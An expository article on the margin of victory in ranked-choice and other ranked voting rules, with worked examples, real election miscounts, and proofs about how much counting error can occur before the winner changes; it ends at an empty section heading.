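# The margin of victory in ranked elections: how far the ballot counts can shift before the winner changes

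## Ranked ballots as a list of counts

In a ranked election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a voting rule determines the winner from those rankings. One well-known rule is instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. It repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) lists Australia, India and Ireland among the countries that use it. Maine has used it for its primaries and federal general elections since 2018 (Rachel Hutchinson, *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District*, 2026), and Washington, D.C., first used it in June 2026 (WTOP News, *Chair of DC elections gives update on tabulating ranked choice votes*, 2026).

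Nearly every such rule determines the winner from only a list of how many voters ranked the candidates in each possible order. These counts can be wrong because a machine skips ballots, a clerk leaves out a batch, a pollster sees only a sample, or a statistician adds noise to protect voters' privacy. The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that must change before the winner changes, so it offers one way to judge whether such errors could have changed the winner.

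The size of a counting error does not by itself determine whether the winner changes. In December 2026, *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the missing votes had flipped a legislative seat. A month earlier, officials in Latah County, Idaho, had found 2,342 early ballots missing from their published results. An early state review indicated that no winner would change, although several contests were fairly close (Gibbs, *Idaho election officials find 2,675 ballots left out of results*, 2026).

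Neither of those was a ranked election, but ranked counts can also be wrong, and a much smaller error can change the winner. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, reconstructs a race with three official candidates and about 26,000 ballots. The county had misconfigured its software, so 235 ballots with a blank or a write-in name in first place counted for none of the three. In the faulty count, Mike Hutchinson had 8,112 first-place votes and Pecolia Manigo had 8,153, so IRV eliminated Hutchinson, and Nick Resnick won the final round. In the corrected count, Hutchinson had 8,227 and Manigo had 8,190, so IRV eliminated Manigo instead, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 votes to 12,165. Resnick, who had already taken office, resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.

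### Rankings, profiles and histograms

An election has m candidates and n voters. A ranking orders all m candidates without ties; for example, abc means a first, b second, c last. There are m choices for first place, m − 1 for second, and so on, so there are m! (m factorial) possible rankings. A profile is the list of all ballots, one ranking per voter. Its histogram is the vector with m! entries that counts the ballots with each ranking.

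Take an election with three candidates and 100 ballots:

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 34 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 6 | 23 |

Its histogram is (34, 6, 12, 19, 6, 23). Many profiles share this histogram, because it doesn't record which voter cast which ballot. *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (Zwicker, 2016) calls the same object a voting situation, and *Accelerating Voting by Quantum Computation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls it a histogram.

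A voting rule is anonymous if its winner depends only on the histogram or, equivalently, if the result never changes when two voters swap ballots. Some real procedures are not anonymous. Zwicker points out that when two chambers of a legislature must both approve a bill, a member of one chamber is not interchangeable with a member of the other. A histogram of all the votes together is then not enough to determine whether the bill passes.

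The winner under a homogeneous rule depends only on the share of ballots carrying each ranking, so replacing every voter with two identical voters, or with fifty, doesn't change the winner. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016) write in *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* that every rule in practical use is both anonymous and homogeneous. Their exception from the research literature is Dodgson's rule, which is anonymous but not homogeneous. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on ballots to beat every rival head to head.

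Because so many rules are homogeneous, some authors fill the histogram with shares instead of counts. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) does this and omits the last entry, which is redundant because the shares add up to one. Shares are convenient for comparing electorates of different sizes, but they leave out the number of voters. Calculating a margin in ballots requires that number, so counts are better here.

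To say how wrong a histogram is, one needs a distance. The L1 distance between two histograms is the sum, over all rankings, of the absolute differences between their entries:

d(h, h′) = Σ |h(r) − h′(r)|, with the sum running over all m! rankings r.

Suppose a recount finds that one of the 34 abc ballots is actually bac. The histogram changes from (34, 6, 12, 19, 6, 23) to (33, 6, 13, 19, 6, 23), and the distance between the two is |34 − 33| + |12 − 13| = 2.

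Changing one ballot lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the L1 distance is two. Hadjibeyli and Wilson give a larger example with five voters. In the first election, two voters cast abc and three cast bac. In the second, two cast bac and three cast cba. The L1 distance is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and three voters must change their ballots to turn the first election into the second. When two histograms have the same total, half the L1 distance between them is always the smallest number of ballots that must change to turn one into the other. A margin counted in ballots can therefore serve as a guarantee about inaccurate counts.

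### The voting rules

A voting rule needs a way to break ties before it can always name a single winner. The 100-ballot election uses the fixed order b, a, c, so the earlier candidate wins a tie for first and the later one is eliminated in a tie for last. This favours b, but some such unfairness is hard to avoid. Zwicker cites a theorem by Moulin about rules that treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike, and never elect someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival. No such rule can always produce a single winner if any whole number from 2 to m divides the number of voters, as 2 divides 100 here. A fixed order gives up equal treatment of candidates but keeps equal treatment of voters, called anonymity, which is the property that matters for working with histograms.

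Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. Here a has 40, b has 31 and c has 29, so a wins.

Plurality is the simplest positional scoring rule. Such a rule assigns points to each place on the ballot, never more to a lower place than to a higher one, and elects the candidate with the highest total. Plurality uses the points (1, 0, …, 0). Veto uses (1, …, 1, 0), which in effect elects the candidate with the fewest last places. The Borda rule uses (m − 1, m − 2, …, 0), so with three candidates a first place earns two points and a second place one. Under Borda, candidate b wins with 2 × 31 + 57 = 119 points, against 2 × 40 + 18 = 98 for a and 2 × 29 + 25 = 83 for c.

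Two rules use first places to remove candidates. Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first places and lets the majority decide between them. IRV repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, and each ballot then counts for its highest remaining candidate. The two rules agree when there are three candidates, as Zwicker notes, but can differ when there are four or more. In the example, c goes out first. Of c's 29 ballots, the 6 that read cab pass to a and the 23 that read cba pass to b, so b wins by 54 to 46 even though a started with nine more first places than b.

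Other rules compare the candidates two at a time. The pairwise margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. In the 100-ballot election:

- b beats a by 54 to 46, a pairwise margin of 8.
- b beats c by 65 to 35, a pairwise margin of 30.
- a beats c by 52 to 48, a pairwise margin of 4.

All three margins are even because the number of ballots is even. When every ballot ranks every candidate, moving one voter from one side of a comparison to the other changes the margin by two, so the pairwise margins are either all even or all odd.

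A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, as b does. "Elect the Condorcet winner" is incomplete as a rule on its own, because such a candidate may not exist. In the corrected Oakland count, for example, McCune finds that Hutchinson beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322.

Several rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one but differ in how they choose a winner when there isn't. Xia defines them as follows.

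- Maximin looks at each candidate's worst pairwise margin and elects the candidate for whom this is highest. The worst margins in the example are 8 for b, −8 for a and −30 for c.
- Copeland gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and a fixed fraction of a point, often one half, for each tie. Candidate b has two points, a has one and c has none.
- Ranked pairs takes the pairs of candidates in order of pairwise margin, largest first, and fixes each result in turn unless it contradicts those already fixed. The candidate at the top of the resulting order wins. Here it fixes b over c, then b over a, then a over c, and the order is bac.

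IRV does not belong with these methods, even though it elects b in the example. *BallotRank* (2026) describes Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, in which Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes, so IRV eliminated him first and Mary Peltola won.

The last rule, Bucklin, scores candidates by how far down the ballots one must go to find majority support for them. In the simplified version that Xia uses, a candidate's score is the smallest t such that more than half the voters place that candidate among their top t, and the lowest score wins. No candidate in the example has more than 50 first places. Counting first and second places together, b appears on 88 ballots, a on 58 and c on 54, so all three score 2. The size of each majority doesn't affect the score, so b wins only because it comes first in the tie-breaking order.

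So a wins under plurality and b wins under all the other rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Voting Methods* notes that such examples are not hard to find. Zwicker gives a starker one with 303 voters, in which the plurality winner leads by a single vote and loses under every other ranked method in the chapter. We therefore need to know which rule produced an election result before we can ask how secure it is.

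### How long the list gets

The histogram has 6 entries with three candidates, 24 with four, 120 with five and 720 with six. Ten candidates make 3,628,800 possible rankings, more than most cities have voters, so nearly all the entries would be zero. Someone who holds all the ballots can easily list just the non-zero entries. A method that must estimate every entry separately, or add noise to every entry, is harder to use because it has to process the zeros too.

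Many voting rules need less information than the full histogram. *Robustness of voting mechanisms to external information in expectation* (2024) gives an example with 15 voters and three candidates, where the full histogram is (1, 4, 2, 2, 5, 1). Plurality needs only the number of first places for each candidate, (5, 4, 6), and in general it needs m counts for m candidates. In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Xia and Conitzer (2010) study this kind of saving systematically. They look for the smallest number of bits that can summarise the votes of one part of the electorate and still determine the winner when combined with the remaining votes.

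Maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs and Borda need only the pairwise margins. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 of these, or 45 for ten candidates. For example, with three candidates and complete rankings, a candidate's Borda score is n plus half the sum of its pairwise margins. For b that is 100 + (8 + 30)/2 = 119, as before.

The IRV winner, by contrast, depends on more than the pairwise margins. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) gives an example with a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R. The ballots are 37% DMR, 3% DRM, 32% RMD and 28% MRD, so IRV eliminates M and elects R. If the 3% who voted DRM move M just above R, M still has the fewest first places and R still wins. If 3% of the electorate switch from RMD to MRD instead, M rises to 31% and R falls to 29%, so R is eliminated and M wins.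 The two changes produce identical pairwise margins but different winners. Finding the IRV winner requires knowing, for each set of candidates who might still be in the race, how many ballots rank each of them highest within that set. With ten candidates, that means 5,120 counts, far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible complete rankings.

The list is longer in real elections, because most places let voters rank only some of the candidates. McCune's table of the Oakland votes has 15 rows instead of 6, since a voter could rank one, two or all three candidates. With five candidates, there are 325 possible kinds of ballot instead of 120.

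Election rules also determine which row a mismarked ballot belongs in. If a voter gives two candidates the same rank, Portland, Maine, ignores that rank and everything after it, while Minneapolis skips only that rank and continues to the next. In Portland's 2021 council election, the software reported an exact tie at 8,529 votes between Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez. A hand recount put Rodriguez ahead by a few votes, and Mazer eventually dropped his legal challenge. McCune calculates that under the Minneapolis rule, the software would have reported a win for Mazer by 8,552 to 8,539.

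## Deciding what counts as a changed outcome

The number of ballots it takes to change an outcome depends on which outcomes count as different. For any voting rule, Xia defines the margin of victory as the smallest number k such that changing k ballots can change the set of winners. Any k of the ballots cast can be changed, to any rankings. The margin therefore describes the worst case. If it is 5, at least one way of changing five ballots would change the set of winners, though many others would not, and changing only four ballots could never change it.

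### Origins in election audits

The definition grew out of work on checking election results. Voting machines can record votes wrongly, and Xia cites a 2007 report of such problems in at least thirty American states. Where each vote has a paper record, officials can compare a random sample of these records with the electronic ones. A landslide needs much less checking than a close race, so officials need to know the margin before deciding how many records to sample.

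The margin follows directly from the winner's lead under plurality, but it is much harder to find under instant-runoff voting (IRV). *Estimating the Margin of Victory for Instant-Runoff Voting* (Cary, 2011) calculates upper and lower bounds, and *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (Magrino, Rivest and Shen, 2011) gives a method for finding the exact figure.

That November, *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011) extended the question to many other rules. Its example has 29 ballots, of which 15 read BAC, 10 read ABC and 4 read CAB. Candidate B wins under both plurality and IRV. Under plurality, B leads A by five first places, so three ballots must change for A to win. Under IRV, C is eliminated first and those four ballots pass to A. B then wins the final round by only 15 to 14, so one changed ballot is enough to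 reverse the result.

*Risk-limiting Audits and the Margin of Victory in Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) defines the margin as the smallest total ballot error that would change the outcome, rather than as a number of ballots, and measures that error differently for different rules. When a rule gives candidates points, the error on one ballot is the sum, over all candidates, of the absolute difference between the points the voter gave and the points the system recorded. The margin is then the score gap between the winner and the runner-up. In the 100-ballot election, this gap is 9 points under plurality and 21 under Borda. One misread ballot can add two points of error under plurality and four under Borda.

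### Ties

Xia's voting rules can return several winners, so the set of winners changes as soon as a rival ties the winner. It also changes when an existing tie ends. If a and b tie under plurality, changing one ballot can leave a as the only winner, so the margin is 1, even if a would have won the tie-break anyway. This convention makes sense where a tie has consequences of its own, as in Portland, where the reported tie led to a hand recount and a legal challenge.

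Ties can also arise partway through a count. For plurality with runoff, Xia treats a candidate as a winner if at least one way of breaking the ties elects them. For IRV and ranked pairs, he fixes the tie-breaking in advance. Finding every candidate who could win under some way of breaking the ties is NP-complete for those two rules, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, follow Magrino and colleagues in taking a more cautious approach. They assume that every tie is broken in whatever way helps change the winner. If the real tie-breaking rule works differently, the calculated margin can be slightly too low, but never too high. This is the better error for anyone using the margin to show that a result is safe, because it might lead to some unnecessary checking but not to false confidence.

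With the fixed tie-breaking order b, a, c, the 100-ballot election always has a single winner, so a tie matters only if it changes the winner. Under IRV, b has 31 first places and c has 29. If one ballot moves from b to c, they have 30 each. An adversary breaking the tie would eliminate b, so the margin would be 1. The fixed order eliminates c instead and b still wins, so a second ballot has to change and the margin is 2. Under maximin and Copeland, the margin is 4 if a tie is enough and 5 with the fixed order. The treatment of ties doesn't affect the plurality and Borda margins in this election.

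Under plurality, each ballot that moves from the winner to a rival shortens the winner's lead over that rival by two. If the rival wins ties, changing the winner takes half the lead in ballots, rounded up. If the current winner wins ties, it takes the smallest whole number greater than half the lead. The tie rule therefore matters only when the lead is even, where it changes the number of ballots by one.

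### Splitting ballots

Xia sometimes gives the margin as half the lead, without rounding, and so do Liu and colleagues. For a lead of 9 that is 4.5 ballots, which makes sense only if ballots can be split. Real ballots can't be, but estimated counts are rarely whole numbers, so a margin that allows fractions of a ballot is useful.

Liu and colleagues define the margin in whole ballots, but in one proof they let each voter divide a total weight of 1 among the rankings in any proportions and take the margin to be the smallest weight that must move for the winner to change. A smallest weight doesn't always exist. If the current winner survives an exact tie, moving any weight above a certain amount will change the winner, but moving exactly that amount will not.

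The fractional margin deals with this by using a greatest lower bound, the largest number that none of the successful weights falls below. For a histogram h with n ballots, it is

F(h) = inf ½ d(h, g),

where "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound, d is the L1 distance, and g runs over all histograms with the same total n and a different winner. The entries of g can be fractions but cannot be negative. As with whole ballots, half the L1 distance is the weight that must move.

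The margins in the 100-ballot election, with ties broken in the order b, a, c, are as follows:

| Rule | Winner | Whole-ballot margin | Fractional margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | 5 | 4.5 |
| Borda | b | 6 | 5.25 |
| Maximin | b | 5 | 4 |
| Copeland | b | 5 | 4 |
| IRV | b | 2 | 1 |

Under plurality, a has 40 first places and b has 31. After four ballots move from a to b, a still leads by 36 to 35. After a fifth, b leads by 36 to 35. Candidate c starts two votes behind b and would need six ballots, so the whole-ballot margin is 5. If ballots can be split, moving a weight of 4.5 from a to b leaves both with 35.5. The tie goes to b, so 4.5 is enough, and any smaller weight leaves a ahead.

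In the other four rows, b is both the winner and first in the tie-breaking order, so moving a weight equal to the fractional margin does not change the winner, but moving slightly more can. Under maximin, for example, b still wins after a weight of exactly 4 has moved, but moving a weight of 4.001 can elect a. The two columns never differ by more than one ballot here. For IRV, though, one ballot is half the whole-ballot margin, so using that margin for counts that contain fractions would make the result look twice as safe as it is.

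### The fractional margin as a limit over copies

For a homogeneous rule, there is another way to describe the fractional margin that involves no split ballots at all. Make k copies of every ballot, find the whole-ballot margin of the enlarged election, and divide by k. The fractional margin is the greatest lower bound of the results. If M(kh) is the whole-ballot margin of k copies of h, then

F(h) = inf M(kh)/k, over k = 1, 2, 3, …

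To see why, we change M(kh) ballots in k copies of h so that the winner changes, then divide every count by k. The result is a split histogram with total n, and it has the same new winner because a homogeneous rule depends only on shares. Reaching this histogram from h requires moving a weight of M(kh)/k, so F(h) is at most M(kh)/k for every k.

For the converse, take any split histogram g with total n and a different winner, and let w be the weight that must move to turn h into g. Choose k so that kg has no fractions. Then kg is an ordinary election with kn whole ballots and the same winner as g, and changing kw ballots turns kh into kg. Hence M(kh) ≤ kw, so M(kh)/k ≤ w. This holds for every such g, so the greatest lower bound of M(kh)/k over all k is at most F(h), and the two are equal.

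(The proof assumes that the weights are fractions and not irrational numbers such as √2. Allowing irrational weights would not lower the margin for the rules in the table. Each of them determines the winner by comparing sums of counts with whole-number coefficients, and there are always fractions arbitrarily close by that give the same comparisons.)

Under plurality, for example, a leads b by 18 in two copies of the 100-ballot election. Moving nine ballots produces a tie, which b wins, and 9/2 = 4.5. If the tie-breaking order put a ahead of b, a would win every tie, and the values would approach 4.5 without reaching it. One, two, three and four copies would give 5, 5, 4.67 and 4.75, and a hundred copies would give 4.51. The sequence does not fall steadily, so the formula uses the greatest lower bound over all k rather than the value for a single convenient k.

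Without homogeneity, the formula can fail. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia 2012) describes an admittedly artificial rule for two candidates, a and b, in which b wins only with a lead of at least n^γ votes, where γ is a fixed number between ½ and 1. If γ = ¾ and there are 16 voters, b needs a lead of 8. If b wins by 12 to 4, moving any weight from b to a makes a the winner, so the fractional margin is 0. But the lead that b needs grows more slowly than the electorate, so copying the ballots makes b safer. With 16 copies, b leads by 128 and needs only 64. M(kh)/k never falls below 1, so copying the ballots doesn't give the correct margin of 0.

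### Adding and removing ballots

All of these margins keep the number of ballots fixed. That suits a misread ballot, but not a lost batch or a person who votes twice. In the 100-ballot plurality election, a leads b by 9. Changing 5 ballots from a to b puts b ahead, because each change reduces the lead by two. Adding a ballot for b or removing one from a reduces it by only one, so either method takes 9 ballots to produce a tie and 10 to put b ahead.

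Blom and colleagues calculate separate IRV margins for added and removed ballots. The margin for added ballots shows whether lost ballots could have changed the result. In Western Australia's 2013 Senate election, officials found during a recount that 1,375 votes had gone missing, and the state had to vote again in 2014. Blom and colleagues point out that knowing the margin might have avoided this expensive repeat. The margin for removed ballots is useful when officials know roughly how many invalid ballots are in the count but not which ones. For example, after the 2013 federal election, Australia's electoral commission investigated almost 19,000 instances of multiple voting.

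The three margins for some American IRV elections, with ties settled in the adversary's favour, are:

| Race | Ballots cast | Changed | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen City Council, 2009 | 2,544 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Pierce County Assessor, 2008 | 312,771 | 1,111 | 2,221 | 2,221 |
| Oakland Mayor, 2014 | 101,431 | 10,201 | 20,402 | 18,283 |

Blom and colleagues list all three margins for 28 races. In every race, the margin for added ballots is either double the margin for changed ballots or one less than double. The margin for removed ballots equals the margin for added ballots in 26 races and is lower in the other two, one of which is the Oakland race.

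Removing ballots can change the outcome with fewer ballots than adding them, because taking a first-place vote from the leader shortens the lead over every rival at once. Suppose three candidates have 40, 35 and 34 first-place votes. Removing seven of the leader's ballots puts the leader last. Doing the same by adding ballots takes 13, six for the second candidate and seven for the third.

Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins*, combine all three kinds of change, counting changed, added and deleted ballots together. They study elections that fill several seats, so for them a change in "the set of winners" means that a different group of people is elected, and does not refer to ties.

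### How far the two margins can differ

The factor of two in these races does not hold in general. Xia proves bounds in both directions, in each case counting a tie as a changed outcome.

One of them, Proposition 3, limits how many added ballots are needed. Suppose that changing a ballot V to V′ would help to unseat the winner. Instead of touching V, one can add V′ along with some other ballots that cancel V out, meaning that V and those ballots together have no effect on the result. How many that takes depends on the rule:

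- Under Borda, maximin, Copeland and ranked pairs, which use only the pairwise margins, the reverse of V is enough. Two added ballots then do the work of one changed ballot.
- Under positional scoring rules in general, the other m − 1 rotations of V cancel it. With three candidates, bca and cab cancel abc, because across the three ballots each candidate takes each place once. That makes m added ballots for each changed one.
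- Under IRV, one ballot with each of the other m! − 1 rankings will do it, which makes m! added ballots for each changed one.

The number of added ballots needed is therefore at most 2, m or m! times the margin, depending on the voting rule, where m is the number of candidates. Maximin reaches its limit of 2 in the 100-ballot election, where a tie takes 4 changed ballots or 8 added ones. The limit for IRV is very weak. With ten candidates, it allows more than 3.6 million added ballots for each changed one, though the ratios in the real races are far lower.

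Theorem 13 gives bounds in the opposite direction for IRV and maximin, under which the margin is never greater than the number of added ballots needed to change the winner. Under IRV, if adding k ballots makes the winner, d, lose, then replacing k existing ballots that rank d first with those k ballots also makes d lose. While d is still in the race, every other candidate has the same votes as if the ballots had been added, and d has k fewer, so d is eliminated at least as early.

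For Copeland and ranked pairs, Xia proves only that the margin is at most on the order of log m times the number of added ballots. A changed ballot can have less effect than an added one. An added ballot that ranks the winner last weakens the winner in every head-to-head contest. Changing an existing ballot weakens the winner only against the rivals that ballot had ranked lower, so it can take several changed ballots to cover all the contests.

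The logarithm comes from how those ballots are chosen. For each rival the winner beats, more than half the ballots rank the winner higher, so some ballot must rank the winner above at least half of these rivals. That ballot is chosen first, and the step is repeated with the remaining rivals, whose number at least halves each time. Xia also shows that this bound is close to the best possible for Copeland, provided that a tie earns less than a win, because in some elections the margin exceeds the number of added ballots by a factor of nearly log m.

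### Bribery and manipulation

Researchers had already studied destructive bribery, a problem very similar to the margin of victory. The question is whether a briber can stop the current winner from being the only winner by paying up to k voters to change their ballots. Xia notes that when a rule always elects a single candidate, this is the same as asking whether the margin is at most k.

An election may be safer if it is hard to calculate whom to bribe, but a margin that is hard to calculate hinders an audit. Rivest and colleagues accordingly list the desired difficulty as "low" for the margin and "high" for bribery. The available information also differs, since a briber usually knows only some of the votes, while someone calculating the margin after an election has all the electronic records.

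In constructive bribery, the aim is to elect a particular candidate, which can take more changed ballots than the margin of victory. Under plurality in the 100-ballot election, electing b takes five changed ballots and electing c takes six. The margin is five, because it doesn't matter who replaces the winner.

Manipulation differs because the voters who change their ballots have their own preferences. Many papers model them as extra voters who have yet to vote, which makes it a question about added ballots. Other papers define the problem as finding the smallest group of existing voters who could change the winner by voting differently. Xia explains in his paper on vote operations that everyone in such a group must prefer the new winner to the old one.

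This restriction can raise the number considerably. The smallest change that elects b under plurality is to switch five ballots from a to b, but those voters prefer a and have no reason to switch. The only voters who prefer b to a and do not already vote for b are the 23 with the ranking cba. Each one who switches to b adds a vote to b but takes none from a, so nine must switch to produce the tie that b wins. Electing c this way would take twelve. The smallest group that could gain by changing its votes therefore has nine members, even though the margin is 5.

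Sarwate and colleagues point out that an auditor checks whether the ballots were counted correctly, and that the voters' true preferences are irrelevant to this. A scanner can misread a ballot marked abc as bac, and five such mistakes would be enough to give b the seat.

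## From a margin to a guarantee about inaccurate counts

Proposition 2 in the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues relates the margin of victory, which is a number of ballots, to the error in a set of counts, which is a distance between two histograms. Under the proposition, two histograms with the same total have the same winner if the L1 distance between them is less than twice the margin of victory of the first. Liu and colleagues needed this result to show that a quantum computer can find the right winner from estimated counts, but it doesn't depend on quantum computing.

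Under plurality, the 100-ballot election has a margin of 5. Candidate a therefore wins in every histogram of 100 whole ballots whose L1 distance from the reported histogram is below 10, no matter which of the six counts are wrong.

The proof turns one histogram, h, into another, g, where both have n ballots. Some rankings have more ballots in h than in g, and these extra ballots are the surplus. Other rankings have fewer, and the missing ballots are the shortfall. Since the totals are equal, the surplus and the shortfall are the same size. Their sum is the L1 distance d(h, g), so each is ½ d(h, g).

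We can turn h into g by moving surplus ballots to the rankings that are short. Each move reduces both the surplus and the shortfall by one ballot, so this takes ½ d(h, g) moves. If g had a different winner, ½ d(h, g) would be at least the margin M(h), the smallest number of ballots that must change to change the winner of h. So when d(h, g) is less than 2M(h), g has the same winner as h.

Suppose a recount of the 100 ballots gives (32, 7, 14, 19, 4, 24) instead of (34, 6, 12, 19, 6, 23). The differences are 2, 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1, so the L1 distance is 8. The original counts have two ballots too many for abc and two too many for cab, and are short of one acb, two bac and one cba. Changing four ballots corrects these errors, which is fewer than the margin of 5, so a must still win. In the recount, a does win, with 39 first places against 33 for b and 28 for c.

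The factor of 2 is there because each changed ballot adds two units of L1 distance. Comparing the L1 distance with the margin itself is also safe, but it allows only half as much error as the proof does.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson note that half the L1 distance divided by n is the total variation distance. This standard measure of the difference between two distributions equals the largest error in the combined share of any group of rankings. In the recount it is 0.04, because the combined share of abc and cab falls from 40% of the ballots to 36% and no other group's share changes by more. So a keeps the seat as long as every group's share is wrong by less than five percentage points.

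No larger radius would work. By definition, changing some set of M(h) ballots changes the winner, and the resulting histogram is at an L1 distance of exactly 2M(h) from h. In the example, switching five ballots from abc to bac elects b at a distance of 10. Many histograms farther away still elect a, but the distance alone doesn't determine which ones.

### When the estimates are not whole numbers

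With the whole-ballot margin, the result can fail for estimates that contain fractions of a ballot. Suppose the estimates differ from the true counts by 4.6 ballots moved from abc to bac. Candidate a then has 35.4 first places and b has 35.6, so b wins, even though the L1 distance of 9.2 is less than 10, twice the margin of 5.

Liu and colleagues define the margin in whole voters, but their proof avoids this problem by switching to split ballots. What it establishes is therefore a statement about the fractional margin F(h):

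If h and g have the same total and no negative entries, and d(h, g) < 2F(h), then h and g have the same winner.

The argument about surplus and shortfall is the same as before, with weight in place of ballots. In the example F(h) is 4.5, so the radius is 9, and the troublesome estimate at 9.2 lies outside it. An estimate at a distance of exactly 9 can also give the wrong winner, because b wins ties against a, so the inequality has to be strict. The radius can't exceed 2F(h), because F(h) is a greatest lower bound and any larger radius includes some histogram with a different winner.

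When both histograms contain only whole numbers, the whole-ballot margin is valid and gives a radius at least as large as the fractional margin does. Otherwise, the fractional margin applies. It never exceeds the whole-ballot margin, so it is also safe to use when it is unclear which one applies.

The mismatch barely affects the main theorem of the 2023 paper, because another step of the proof gives a tighter bound than the theorem needs. Proposition 1 shows that, with high probability, the L1 error of the adjusted estimates is below M(h), half the permitted 2M(h). For all five rules in the earlier table of margins, M(h) is at most 2F(h), so an error below M(h) is small enough to preserve the winner. Under IRV, where M(h) = 2 and F(h) = 1, it is only just small enough. In an exact tie, even a very small error can change the winner. If two candidates have 50 votes each and the tie-breaking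 order favours a, then M(h) is 1 but F(h) is 0. An estimate of 49.9 to 50.1 has an L1 error of 0.2 and elects b.

### When the totals differ

Counts estimated separately usually don't add up to n, and neither do counts from a scanner that reads some ballots twice. The surplus and the shortfall are then unequal, so the proof fails at its first step. For the proof to apply, the counts must first be adjusted to total n in a way that can't change their winner.

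Let e be the estimated histogram, N its total, and D = d(e, h) its L1 error before any adjustment. Liu and colleagues add the same amount, (n − N)/m!, to every ranking's count. This amount is negative when N exceeds n. The step relies on a property called cancelling out, which *How Private Is Your Voting?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) defines to mean that adding one copy of every ranking to an election never changes the winner.

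Most of the rules in the first section have this property. Adding one copy of every ranking gives all candidates the same number of extra points under a positional scoring rule. It also leaves every pairwise margin unchanged, because each ranking cancels its reverse. Under IRV, all remaining candidates gain the same number of votes in each round.

Bucklin is an exception, although the 2018 paper lists it among the rules covered by a theorem that assumes cancelling out. Suppose 54 voters cast abc and 46 cast bca. More than half the voters put a first, so a has a Bucklin score of 1 and wins. Adding five copies of each possible ranking brings the total to 130 ballots, so a majority now requires 66. Candidate a has only 64 first places. Counting first and second places together, a appears on 74 ballots, b on 120 and c on 66, so all three candidates score 2. Candidate b now wins under the tie-breaking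 order b, a, c, and would also win if the rule broke ties by the size of the majority.

The alternative is to rescale the estimates by multiplying each one by n/N. This leaves the winner unchanged if the rule is homogeneous, as Bucklin is. Rescaling also requires fewer assumptions about the rule, because cancelling out only covers adding whole copies of every ranking, and adding a fraction of a copy requires homogeneity as well.

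Rescaling can increase the error, but it can at most double it. Let s be the rescaled histogram. Every entry of e changes by the same proportion, so the total change is

d(s, e) = |n/N − 1| × N = |n − N|.

The two totals can't differ by more than the sum of the errors in the individual counts, so |n − N| ≤ D. By the triangle inequality,

d(s, h) ≤ d(s, e) + d(e, h) ≤ |n − N| + D ≤ 2D.

Rescaling can double the error. Suppose the estimate of the 100-ballot election is perfect except that it leaves out all six acb ballots. The raw error is 6. Rescaling from 94 to 100 leaves acb at zero and spreads six extra ballots over the other rankings, so the error becomes 12. A raw error below F(h) is always small enough, because rescaling at most doubles it, which keeps it below 2F(h). If both totals are known, D + |n − N| is a tighter bound than 2D whenever the totals differ by less than D.

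Adding an equal amount to every ranking satisfies the same inequalities, since the amounts also total |n − N|. Its worst case is slightly better, because it multiplies the error by at most 2(1 − 1/m!), which is 5/3 with three candidates. When the six acb ballots are missing, adding one ballot to every ranking gives an error of 10, compared with 12 for rescaling. But adding equal amounts can produce negative counts. If N is larger than n, every ranking loses (N − n)/m! ballots, so any estimate smaller than that becomes negative. This is hard to avoid with ten candidates, since most rankings have no ballots. The proof of Proposition 2 moves ballots that voters cast, so it doesn't cover a histogram with negative entries.

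The conclusion can also be false for such a histogram. Suppose ten voters all cast abc and the rule is Borda, so a has 20 points and b has 10. The most efficient way to help b is to change abc to bca, which closes the gap by three points per ballot. The fractional margin is 10/3, and the radius is about 6.67. Now suppose the adjusted estimate has 10 ballots for abc, 2.6 for bca and −2.6 for acb. Its L1 distance from the truth is only 5.2, but b wins by 15.2 points to 14.8. Moving weight from acb to bca closes the gap by four points per ballot. No change to the real ballots could do this, because nobody cast acb.

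Subtracting the same amount from every ranking's count produces exactly these numbers if the original estimate, in the order used for the 100-ballot election, is (12.6, 0, 2.6, 5.2, 2.6, 2.6). That estimate totals 25.6 for ten voters, so every ranking loses 2.6. An estimate that bad is far-fetched, and any negative counts in the 2023 proof would be small, but they still leave a gap in it. For homogeneous rules, rescaling closes the gap without weakening the bound in the proof. Liu and colleagues show that, with high probability, each raw count is wrong by less than M(h)/(2 × m!). The raw L1 error is then below M(h)/2, and rescaling at most doubles it, which gives the same bound of M(h) that they obtain. Their algorithm wouldn't change, because it finds the winner from the unadjusted estimates and the adjustment appears only in the proof.

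### A margin known in advance and a margin computed from the counts

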